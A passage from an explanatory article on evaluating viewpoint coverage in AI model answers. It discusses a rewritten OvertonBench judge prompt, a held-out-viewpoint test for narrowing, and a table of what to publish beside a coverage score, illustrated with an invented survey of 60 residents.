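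Fu and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for OvertonBench's automated judge. The original instructions ask whether a particular person would feel the whole answer represents their view. The new ones ask whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches it. Fu and colleagues argue that the original favours answers that take one side, and they present their version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement. The change fits the aim of including every viewpoint. But it also favours the kind of answer their training produces, and someone whose view gets one clear sentence may not feel well represented. Scores under both sets of instructions would show how much of the improvement depends on the change.

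A developer can test for narrowing by withholding some viewpoints from the reward. With a catalogue of nine entries, the developer might reward coverage of six and track the other three separately. If coverage of the six rises while coverage of the three falls, the model is learning to leave out viewpoints that aren't on the rewarded list. Some of the withheld entries should come from people the catalogue's builder found in a different way, because entries from the same source may be too similar to the rewarded ones.

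### What to publish beside a score

A coverage score needs several facts reported beside it, in addition to the population, which Wu and Bodhwani recommend naming. The table gives an example for the invented survey of 60 residents and an answer that covers four of the nine viewpoints, those with 24, 8, 5 and 2 holders.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Adult residents' main views on whether the city should close more streets to cars, spring 2026, with no minimum level of support |
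| Grain | A policy plus its main reason |
| Sample | 60 residents picked at random, and nobody from outside the city |
| Singletons | 2 of the 9 viewpoints |
| Unseen share | About 3.3% |
| Coverage, with bounds | 0.44, or 0.40 to 0.50 with one viewpoint missing and 0.20 to 0.75 with eleven missing |
| Coverage without singletons | 0.57 |
| Weighted coverage, with bounds | 0.65, or 0.63 to 0.66 |
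| Validity | 0.80, with one unlisted position that nobody has checked |
| Human baseline | Three council officers who described the dispute at the same length covered five viewpoints on average (0.56) |

Weighted coverage is less precise than its narrow bounds suggest. The bounds account only for missing viewpoints, and with 60 people, sampling error alone is about 0.12 in either direction.

The human baseline should come from people doing the same task as the model. Most people asked for their own opinion would give one viewpoint, so their individual coverage would be very low. Here the officers, like the model, were asked to set out the whole dispute. Their average coverage of 0.56 suggests that much of the model's shortfall comes from the difficulty of fitting nine viewpoints into one answer.

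An evaluator who compares models should also publish the text of every unlisted position and name the model that produced it. Someone who later completes the catalogue can then rescore the answers and see whether the ranking changes.
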